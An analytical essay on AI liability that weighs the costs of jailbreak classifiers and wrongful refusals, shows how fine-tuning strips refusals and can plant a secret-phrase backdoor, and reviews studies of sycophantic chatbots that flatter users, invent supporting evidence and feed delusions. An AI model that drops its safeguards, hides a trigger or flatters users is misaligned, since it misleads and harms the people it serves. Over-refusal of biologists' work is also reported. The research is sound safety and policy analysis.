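Suppose an average answer costs 1 cent to produce, though real costs vary a lot with the model and the length of the answer. The 2025 classifiers would then add about 0.24 cents per query, or $2.37 per thousand. The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the older system's overhead, not of the cost of running the model. If that overhead was 23.7%, the new system adds about 0.8% to the cost of each answer, which is roughly 8 cents per thousand queries, or $83,000 per billion.

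Developing and testing the safeguard costs more. OpenAI spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is over $1.4 million. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the model's launch.

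A developer pays these costs once, however many businesses use its model. If 5,000 deployers each repeated OpenAI's search, they would spend $7 billion in total. If each spent 1% as much, the total would be $70 million, and each would search far less thoroughly.

Deployers' filters would also cost more to run. A deployer that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the internal activity that a probe reads, so it would need separate classifiers. The cheapest design in the table that uses separate classifiers costs about 66 cents per thousand queries, eight times as much as the one with the probe.

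When deployers use different filters, a jailbreak that defeats one may fail against another. But a person who wants instructions for a nerve agent needs only one deployer with a bad filter, and if 1% of the 5,000 deployers have bad filters, that person has 50 to choose from.

### Refusing the wrong people

Wrongful refusals probably cost more than the computing. In a million queries, the newest system in the table refuses about 500. Some refusals are correct, but if nearly all are mistakes and each costs the user $1 in time and annoyance, they cost about $500, compared with $83 for the computing. On these figures, refusals are the larger cost if each costs the user more than about 17 cents.

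Hand's formula can then give a rough idea of whether the safeguard is worth having. For a service that handles a billion queries a year, computing and refusals together cost $583,000. If a chemical attack would do $1 billion of harm, the classifiers are worth running if they cut the yearly chance of one by more than about 1 in 1,700. If the service also spends $1.4 million a year searching for jailbreaks, the required reduction rises to about 1 in 500. Nobody knows how much the classifiers actually reduce the chance of an attack, but the reduction needed to justify them is small.

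Refusals affect some users more than others, which the average does not show. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The service sent those queries to a less capable model, so users still got an answer, though perhaps a worse one. In August 2026, a retrained classifier cut these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, which helped people with everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. It still diverted queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

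Biologists therefore bore much of the burden of a safeguard that protects everyone. Anthropic defended the blocks by saying that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. If so, the blocks burdened biologists much less than a delay would have, and everyone else gained. A more accurate classifier would still have been a far smaller burden on biologists.

Fixing a jailbreak can create new mistakes. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

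### What a deployer can add

The pharmacy chain could limit its assistant to the medicines it sells and the orders it takes. Customers have little need to discuss explosives with it, so the limit would barely reduce its usefulness. A general chat service would lose much of its value if it narrowed its subject in this way.

Even a general service can prevent many harmful responses with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model before each conversation. Anthropic, which is both developer and deployer for Claude.ai, tested Fable 5.1 with and without the prompt it uses there, leaving the additional safeguards off both times. With the prompt, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response fell from 5.3% to 0.5%. The share of sensitive but legitimate requests that the model wrongly refused rose from zero to 0.34%.

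This is a cheap precaution, and Anthropic encourages businesses that build on its models to take it. The developer could build the same caution into the model itself, but it might then get in the way of a drug charity that needs to discuss safer injecting. (Many of the failures were answers of roughly this kind, which discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail.)

Banning an account is also cheap, but a banned user can open another one. Identity checks would make bans last longer. At an assumed $2 each, checking a million users would cost $2 million, or $200,000 per dangerous user if ten of them intended serious harm. Some honest customers would leave rather than hand over a passport. Checking only the people who want risky capabilities is cheaper. Vetting 5,000 security researchers at $50 each, for instance, would cost $250,000. Anthropic has chosen something like this for Mythos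 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for approved users.

Operating without identity checks can also be disruptive. The Amazon report led the US government to put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, which required Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 users did not regain access until July 1.

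A company has to find the users who misuse its model before it can ban them. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude judge the safety of each conversation right after replying. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. On Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

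A 1% false positive rate produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a system with these error rates would flag 78 of them and about 10,000 harmless ones. It can help a human reviewer decide where to look, but it is far too inaccurate to ban people automatically.

### Blaming the user or the gatekeeper

Jack Solowey's commentary for the Cato Institute opposed the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable for uses of their tools that break securities law, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. He argued that even an individual with no legal training, not just a securities firm like the one mentioned earlier, can avoid a violation more cheaply than the provider. The individual needs advice about one planned activity, while the provider would have to guard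 against every possible violation.

Solowey also expected plaintiffs and regulators to go after the provider because it is rich and well known, leaving it to pay for what someone else did. He objected that the bill would attribute the user's state of mind to the provider, although private securities fraud claims normally require intent to deceive.

His argument about costs applies well to people who might break the law by accident. Someone planning a fraud already knows it is illegal, and legal advice won't stop them.

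The argument for holding the user responsible is stronger when the misuse is deliberate. A manufacturer can design out a common mistake with one change, which saves all its customers the effort of being careful. Designing out malice is much harder because malicious users look for a way around each change, and the manufacturer has to keep paying for new ones. Insurers make a similar distinction and generally refuse to cover damage that a policyholder causes on purpose.

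The case for making the developer liable is that when a product has hundreds of millions of users, some will try to misuse it whatever the legal penalty, and changing the product may be the only way to reduce the total harm. The developer is then a gatekeeper, someone who can prevent wrongdoing by withholding what the wrongdoer needs, as a pharmacist does by refusing to fill a forged prescription. A liable developer could still offer the product, raising its price to cover the harm that remains.

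That assumes the developer can collect enough of the product's value to pay for the harm. Suppose an answer is worth $5 to a researcher, earns the developer 2 cents and carries 10 cents of expected harm. The answer is well worth giving, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose 8 cents by giving it. Unless it could charge researchers more, it would refuse. Strict liability could therefore produce more of the wrongful refusals that biologists complain about. A negligence rule would reduce this problem, but a court would then have to decide how much refusing is reasonable. The court could start from the measured costs of classifiers.

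A gatekeeper also prevents harm only if the user can't get the same help elsewhere. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit one software flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same. Users can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further to remove the safeguards.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks takes into account what the user gains over the tools already available. One of its examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious if nothing else could find the flaw. Today it would rate zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A court could make the same comparison before deciding how much of a loss the developer could have prevented.

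### A nerve agent and an early refill

Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. The developer can recognise the request without knowing anything about the deployer's business, and one set of classifiers can protect every product built on the model. The user should still be liable, but damages are unlikely to deter someone planning a chemical attack. Of the parties that liability is likely to influence, the developer can therefore prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which makes the gatekeeper argument the stronger one.

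Curl and Rozenshtein suggest joint and several liability for output that is harmful in every context, which would give deployers a reason to act as well. That could be useful if it made them choose a well-protected model, but it would be wasteful if it led thousands of them to build their own chemical-weapons filters. Few subjects are as clearly harmful in every context as nerve agents, however. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, for example.

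Suppose a customer talks the pharmacy chain's AI assistant into releasing opioids early without the required pharmacist's approval. To the developer, this looks like any other refill request, but the chain can see from its records that it is the customer's third early refill this month.

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests for early refills are dishonest, and each would cause $500 of harm. If the developer's classifier blocked all 10,000, it would prevent $50,000 of harm. It would also turn away 9,900 honest patients, at a cost of $198,000 if each lost $20 worth of time. The pharmacy chain could instead check its own records for 10 cents a request. If those checks caught 80 of the dishonest requests and wrongly delayed 99 honest ones, they would prevent $40,000 of harm for about $3,000, including the patients' lost time.

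The chain should take the precaution in this case, and making the developer liable would probably lead to worse service for honest patients. Solowey's argument is also more convincing here than for the nerve agent, because the chain has the customer's name, address and prescription, and so has a realistic chance of making a dishonest customer pay.

Some security work needs checks by both the developer and the deployer. A penetration tester attacks a client's computers, with permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Anthropic notes that this differs from a crime only in who does the work and with what authorisation. It decided to block such requests in Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it could trust. A security firm that deploys the model has the client's signed permission on file, which the developer can't see. The cheapest arrangement may be for the developer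 to vet the firm once and for the firm to check the permission for each job. If the firm then lets an unauthorised attack through, it should bear the loss.

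## Safety lost when a model is fine-tuned

Developers test their safeguards on the models they release. If someone then fine-tunes one of these models, the new version may answer requests that the original refused. This can happen without anyone attempting a jailbreak, and the fine-tuner may not notice.

If the health-software firm in the pharmacy example trained the model on 50,000 polite, accurate answers about tablets, it would have little reason to suspect that the training could make the assistant more willing to help with fraud.

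### How harmless data can weaken refusals

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If θ stands for the weights the developer released and Δθ for the fine-tuner's changes to them, fine-tuning looks for the Δθ that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ).

Here aᵢ is the desired answer in example i, uᵢ is the user's message and sᵢ is the system prompt. Minimising the sum makes the desired answers as likely as possible. But the sum covers only the fine-tuner's own examples, so if none of them contains a refusal, it does not penalise changes that make the model worse at refusing.

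*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) suggests two reasons why fine-tuning can make a model less safe. New training may overwrite some of what the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Helpfulness also conflicts with refusal, and a dataset in which the model always helps reinforces only helpfulness.

The researchers fine-tuned two models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, and a small version of Llama 2, which Meta lets people download. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories based on the developers' usage policies. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5, the most harmful grade.

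| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | – | 0% → 18.8% |

Fine-tuning consistently weakened safety more on requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other requests. Training in larger steps or smaller batches than the official guidelines recommend generally weakened safety further, so an inexperienced fine-tuner may lose more of it than an expert using the same data.

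Deliberate removal was much easier. Ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

Later studies have found the same problem in other models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, although less than training on harmful data did. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the jailbreak success rate on audio models from single digits to as high as 87%. That figure is closer to a worst case than an average, because the researchers had selected the riskiest recordings.

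Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues found this effect, known as emergent misalignment, in 2025. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. After training on risky financial data, the model's share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

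A financial firm could train an assistant on data like this without intending harm, for instance by using the messages of its most aggressive salespeople. Most of these experiments used models far weaker than the best of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to those models. The results are still a good reason to retest a model after changing it.

### Who can notice the loss

The fine-tuner knows what is in its data and what the product is for, but may know very little about the original safety training. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, and that the developer need not know how anyone will fine-tune it.

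The developer knows what the model refused at release and already has tests for those refusals. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. A developer could use such predictions to warn its customers about weak spots, but the fine-tuned model would still need testing.

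The deployer sees how the model answers real customers, which the other two parties may not see. But a deployer that never used the original model, such as a pharmacy chain, can't tell that the fine-tuned model now answers requests the original refused. It is also likely to learn of the problem only after a customer has received a bad answer.

### What a second safety test costs

The simplest precaution is to run the same safety test before and after fine-tuning. Suppose each answer costs 1 cent to produce and 3 cents for a stronger model to grade. The 330-question test would then cost $13.20 a run, or $26.40 for both. A firm that retrained its model every month would spend about $172 a year on 13 runs, one before the first retraining and one after each.

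The firm should also test for dangers specific to its business, though this costs more because it requires an expert. If a pharmacist spent two minutes reviewing each of 300 answers at $100 an hour, that would add $1,000. A 74-hour search for jailbreaks by skilled testers, like the one Trajectory Labs ran on Claude Fable 5.1, would cost about $11,100 at $150 an hour.

Testing a fine-tuned model prevents harm only if someone acts on the result, for example by adding examples of refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this with the Alpaca dataset. With 500 refusals added, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning was 19.7%, compared with 31.8% without them. Adding 1,000 did no better (22.1%), and no version was as safe as the original model.

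If the finished product receives 10,000 harmful requests a year and each harmful answer does $5 of damage, fine-tuning on Alpaca alone would add 2,630 harmful answers a year, or $13,150 of damage. The 500 refusals would prevent $6,050 of that damage, which easily justifies paying for the automated test and probably the pharmacist. The skilled testers would be worth hiring only if their work led to fixes that removed at least 84% of the added damage. If the product received a hundred times as many harmful requests, the fixes would need to remove less than 1% of it.

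Keeping a model safe can also make it worse at its task. *RefusalGuard* describes a training method that preserves refusals much better than ordinary fine-tuning. But in a test with harmful training data, Qwen2.5 7B scored 63.5% on maths problems with this method and 72.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, a difference that would matter to a maths tutoring company.

Qi and colleagues argue that a company fine-tuning a tutor for schoolchildren must make the same safety investment as the original developer. That seems too demanding if it means spending as much. The company needs to find out which safeguards its own training damaged and repair them, which should cost far less than building them did. If it can't, it can use the original model with a good system prompt.

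If the short test has 30 questions in a category, a model could pass all of them and still have a true failure rate of up to about 10%. The test also works only if the fine-tuner is honest. Qi and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of the test questions without the phrase and 63.3% with it.

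### Fine-tuning on the developer's computers

When a developer offers fine-tuning as a service, the customer uploads its data and the developer does the training. The developer can therefore inspect the data, add examples of refusals, test the resulting model and withdraw access if it is dangerous. It can also keep running the classifiers it uses against jailbreaks.

Inspecting the data is the weakest of these precautions. Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, which flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers. GPT-4 flagged all 100, so better screening was possible. But neither flagged any of ten innocent-looking examples written to teach a model obedience. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on those ten raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. Ordinary datasets such as Alpaca may contain nothing to flag. Inspection also means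 looking through a customer's files, which is a serious drawback if they are pharmacy records.

Testing the finished model avoids both problems, and the developer can spread the cost of writing the test over all its customers. By late 2023, more than 18,000 organisations were using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows fine-tuning (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*). If each had fine-tuned one model, testing them all at $13.20 each would have cost about $238,000.

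When the developer hosts the fine-tuning, it can probably prevent accidental damage to general safeguards most cheaply. The fine-tuner is better placed to test for dangers in its own field, such as wrong drug doses.

### Fine-tuning downloaded weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't see who is training them or on what data, so its last chance to act is before release. It could fine-tune the model on ordinary data and publish how its refusals change. It could also supply a safety test and a set of refusal examples with the weights. A licence can require fine-tuners to run the test, but the developer can't easily check whether they did.

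Williams and colleagues suggest that a firm with the model's weights may be better able to find and fix problems than one that fine-tunes through a developer's service. For example, after Llama 3.3 70B was trained on risky financial data, adjusting its internal activity as it ran cut the misaligned share from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%. The adjustment used a pattern of honest behaviour taken from the original model. A customer of a hosted service usually can't do this because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

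With downloaded weights, the fine-tuner is thus usually the least-cost avoider for accidental damage. Someone who removes the safeguards on purpose may be as hard to deter as the jailbreakers discussed earlier. The only other party who could have acted is the developer, which would have had to withhold the weights from everyone or find safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Withholding the weights would be a very expensive way to prevent a tutoring company from accidentally removing a model's refusals, but it might be worthwhile for a model that could help make a nerve agent.

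### The law on component suppliers

Under American product-liability law, the supplier of a sound component is generally not liable just because another firm built it into a dangerous product. The supplier can be liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in designing the component into the finished product and that caused the defect.

Beatriz Botero Arcila's *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) applies this body of law to AI. She argues that courts should consider the parties' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the context of deployment, whether a supplier should have foreseen the specific use and risk, and how far each party took part in the outcome. The efficiency factor is close to the least-cost avoider test, and the others help decide whether a party knew enough to act.

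Fine-tuning is hard to fit into this doctrine because the base model may be sound when it leaves the developer. Qi and colleagues thought that fine-tuning might break the causal link between the developer and the harm. But Meta's guide to Llama 2 recommended fine-tuning it for particular products, so Meta could hardly call the practice unforeseeable. If ordinary fine-tuning reliably removes a model's refusals, a developer that recommends it should at least warn customers. A developer that hosts the training also plays a larger part in making the final product than one that only publishes weights.

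An early case suggests that American courts may be open to such claims. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed claims against Google to proceed on a component-part theory, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. The suit concerned a child's suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it had not found Google liable.

In a report for Mozilla, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Botero Arcila warns that AI accidents may result from several firms' mistakes and that the systems' opacity makes these hard to trace. When a model has been fine-tuned, the evidence is unusually good if someone has kept the original. A court can have an expert give both versions the same request, and if only the fine-tuned one complies, the fine-tuning probably caused the failure.

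### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "providers". According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, Article 25 makes another firm the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. For example, a firm that turned a general office assistant into a tool for deciding university admissions would become a provider.

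A modification is "substantial" if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system, and if it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. The new provider then takes over the original provider's role for that version, though the original provider must usually share information with it. Sharing information makes sense on cost grounds because the original provider still has knowledge that the fine-tuner needs.

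It is less clear when lost refusals would count as a substantial modification. Failing to refuse malware requests might not affect an admissions tool's compliance, and a general chatbot may not be high-risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification. The high-risk rules apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

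The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a firm that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They suggest treating a change as significant if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the firm's duties cover only the modification.

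That threshold is far above the amount of training that can remove safeguards. For a given model, the computing needed is roughly proportional to the amount of text it trains on. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so a fine-tuner would have to use about 667 billion to reach a third. Qi and colleagues raised Llama 2's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples, each used five times. If each example was 500 tokens long, the threshold is about 27 million times the 25,000 tokens they used. A harmless dataset of 10 million tokens would also be about 67,000 times too small to reach it.

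The threshold may not work well for dangerous new abilities either. Williams and colleagues cite research on improvements made to models after their original training. Most of those studied raised test scores more than using five times as much computing power in training would have. The fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The amount of computing is a bad measure for deciding who must check for lost safeguards, though the Commission has reasons for choosing it. A firm can estimate its computing before it starts, and the high threshold spares thousands of small businesses from paperwork. Some of a provider's duties, such as summarising its training data, also matter more when there is a lot of data. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and that it may revise its approach. The European Commission's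 *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not binding and apply only to the AI Act. A fine-tuner below the threshold could therefore still be liable to someone it harms.

### Should regulators target fine-tuners directly?

Williams and colleagues use the term "downstream developers" for fine-tuners and others who modify a model, for instance by connecting it to new tools. One argument for regulating them directly is that a regulator could act against a dangerous modification without relying on the original developer. Honest firms would also know what they had to check, and even a simple duty to register would let regulators know who was modifying what. If rules covered only the original developer, a company could evade them by setting up a subsidiary to do the training it was not allowed to do itself.

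The main objection is the number of firms and people involved. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Small firms might leave the market or ignore the rules, and regulators would struggle to check them all. Some fine-tuners also lack the access needed to find or repair the damage. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused harm, although they think this may be partly because causation is hard to prove.

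Putting the duties on the original developer also has drawbacks. A cautious developer might forbid useful changes or monitor its customers closely, and many of the possible duties would be impractical for models whose weights can be downloaded. Williams and colleagues still expect such duties to be necessary. They recommend combining these duties with voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers, and adding rules for downstream developers only if serious risks remain.

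For those rules, they sketch a test based mainly on safeguards. It would cover anyone who intentionally or knowingly makes a significant change to the safeguards of an already regulated model. It would also cover anyone who modifies such a model and has other reasons to believe the modification created an unacceptable risk, such as a developer's warning or the use of a large amount of computing power.

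This fits the problem much better than a compute threshold, but the word "knowingly" creates a loophole. A firm that fine-tunes on harmless data and never tests the result does not know that the model has lost its refusals, so it might escape the rules. Requiring any firm that sells a fine-tuned model, or uses one to serve customers, to test the model before and after fine-tuning would close most of that loophole for about $26 a model. Hobbyists who share a model that almost nobody uses could reasonably be exempt.

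## Sycophancy in chat assistants

Sycophancy can start in the training that developers use to make a model helpful, earlier than the fine-tuning that can accidentally remove its refusals. People rate the model's answers, often preferring those that agree with them, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred.

### How human ratings reward agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mechanism mathematically. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The developer first shows people pairs of answers to the same message and asks which is better. It uses their choices to build a reward model, which gives every answer a score, r. In the most widely used version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

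1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

Suppose a customer writes that antibiotics cure colds. If raters prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects the mistake 60% of the time, the agreeing answer ends up with a score about 0.41 higher. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The developer then trains the model to earn higher scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the idealised case, the trained model's chance of giving an answer is proportional to

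(original chance) × e^(βr),

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the model originally agreed with the customer 30% of the time, a β of 1 raises that to 39% and a β of 5 raises it to 76%. A slight bias among the raters becomes a strong one in the model.

This kind of training only shifts the balance between answers a model already gives, so it would not change a model that always corrected the mistake. But most models answer some questions inconsistently. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried.

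### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, included fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

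The update did well in automated tests of maths, coding and chat. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial was very unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, which was what the training had wrongly taught the model to aim for.

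OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good, to give expert testers more weight and to let volunteers try some versions early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it was also changing its core training techniques and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. One change to a reward signal had therefore altered the advice all of them were getting, and OpenAI was able to reverse it on its own.

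### What flattering answers do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a written scenario and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed participants' average ratings, compared with the critical ones.

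| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Scenario, with a reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

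These experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than from flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply but found that readers often took it as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. These outcomes differ somewhat from those Cheng and colleagues measured, but the result suggests that flattery looks less harmful when it is compared with a neutral chatbot.

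In a three-week study of 1,364 people, repeated use of a flattering chatbot slightly lowered satisfaction with real-life social contact but didn't reduce time spent with other people. Its users rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of a neutral chatbot.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared decisions made with and without a chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning and then, in some cases, talked to an AI before deciding. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their first leanings, and the gap between those leaning in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82%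 of whom had expected the gap to grow.

The likely explanation is that the chatbot's answers also contained useful information. On questions with a correct answer, it made people more accurate. A version told to be more sycophantic helped less but was still no worse than having no chatbot. Sycophancy therefore seems to make advice less useful, but not always worse than no advice. This may not carry over from choosing an investment to asking who was right in a quarrel, where the user has a reason to want one particular answer.

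In the same study, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, producing some of the most recent measurements of sycophancy across models. On average, those models were about as sycophantic as the one in the experiment, and newer models were not clearly more or less sycophantic than older ones.

### Can users protect themselves?

A user can guard against sycophancy by asking the assistant to argue the other side, describing a quarrel as if it had happened to somebody else, or asking a friend. Each takes a minute or two, but the user has to realise that a check is needed.

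People can spot sycophancy when it is obvious. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones. They find it harder to spot when the flattery concerns their own lives. Participants in the Cheng experiments often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". They rated its answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Telling them a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in the reply but did not protect them from its influence.

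A warning about sycophancy itself might work better than a label. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a simulation. The simulated user is unsure whether vaccines are safe and reasons perfectly from the evidence she hears. In each round, she states an opinion and the chatbot reports one piece of evidence, which shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5. If she thinks the chatbot is impartial, she becomes 99% sure of the false view once the reports supporting it outnumber those against it by 12.

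In a simulation, a user who reasoned carefully almost never went wrong within 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot always told her what she wanted to hear, inventing evidence if necessary, she went wrong half the time. Restricting it to true statements helped, but it could still choose the ones that suited her. Warning her that it might be sycophantic also helped, but didn't eliminate the risk. The simulation can't show how often real people would go wrong, but it shows that careful reasoning and a warning may not be enough to protect them.

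There is still a reasonable case for leaving users to deal with sycophancy themselves. Someone seeking encouragement before a job interview does not need a list of their weaknesses, and adults are free to choose friends who agree with them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% preferred the flattering one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users value its validation as a kind of accessible therapy, while others worry that it reinforces bad decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann's results also support trusting users, because their participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People who used AI at least weekly were no easier to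 flatter, since talking to the chatbot narrowed the gap between opposite leanings more in that group than in the other participants.

For most everyday questions, a clear warning and a choice of styles may be all that adults need. These measures fail when the flattery harms someone who did not choose it, such as the other person in a quarrel, or when the user's judgment is impaired. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which users were caught up in delusions. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had grand significance. Someone in that state is unlikely to look for the setting that makes the chatbot more critical.

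### What the developer can change

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false claim. In the antibiotics example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' bias and keep the rate of agreement at 30% during training. The developer would need a larger penalty to lower the rate. Applying the penalty also requires identifying false claims, which is easy for antibiotics but hard for a quarrel between sisters.

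Testing for sycophancy before release is very cheap. Cheng and colleagues used 11,587 prompts to compare models. If producing and grading an answer costs 4 cents, as assumed earlier, running all of them would cost about $463, and a developer could test ten versions of a model for less than $5,000. The developer should also check that reducing sycophancy hasn't made the model argue with users who are right.

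The larger cost may be lost business. Participants in the Cheng experiments rated their willingness to return to the flattering chatbot 13% higher. If a service with 500 million users and $10 billion in yearly revenue lost 1% of that revenue by flattering people less, it would lose $100 million a year, far more than testing would cost.

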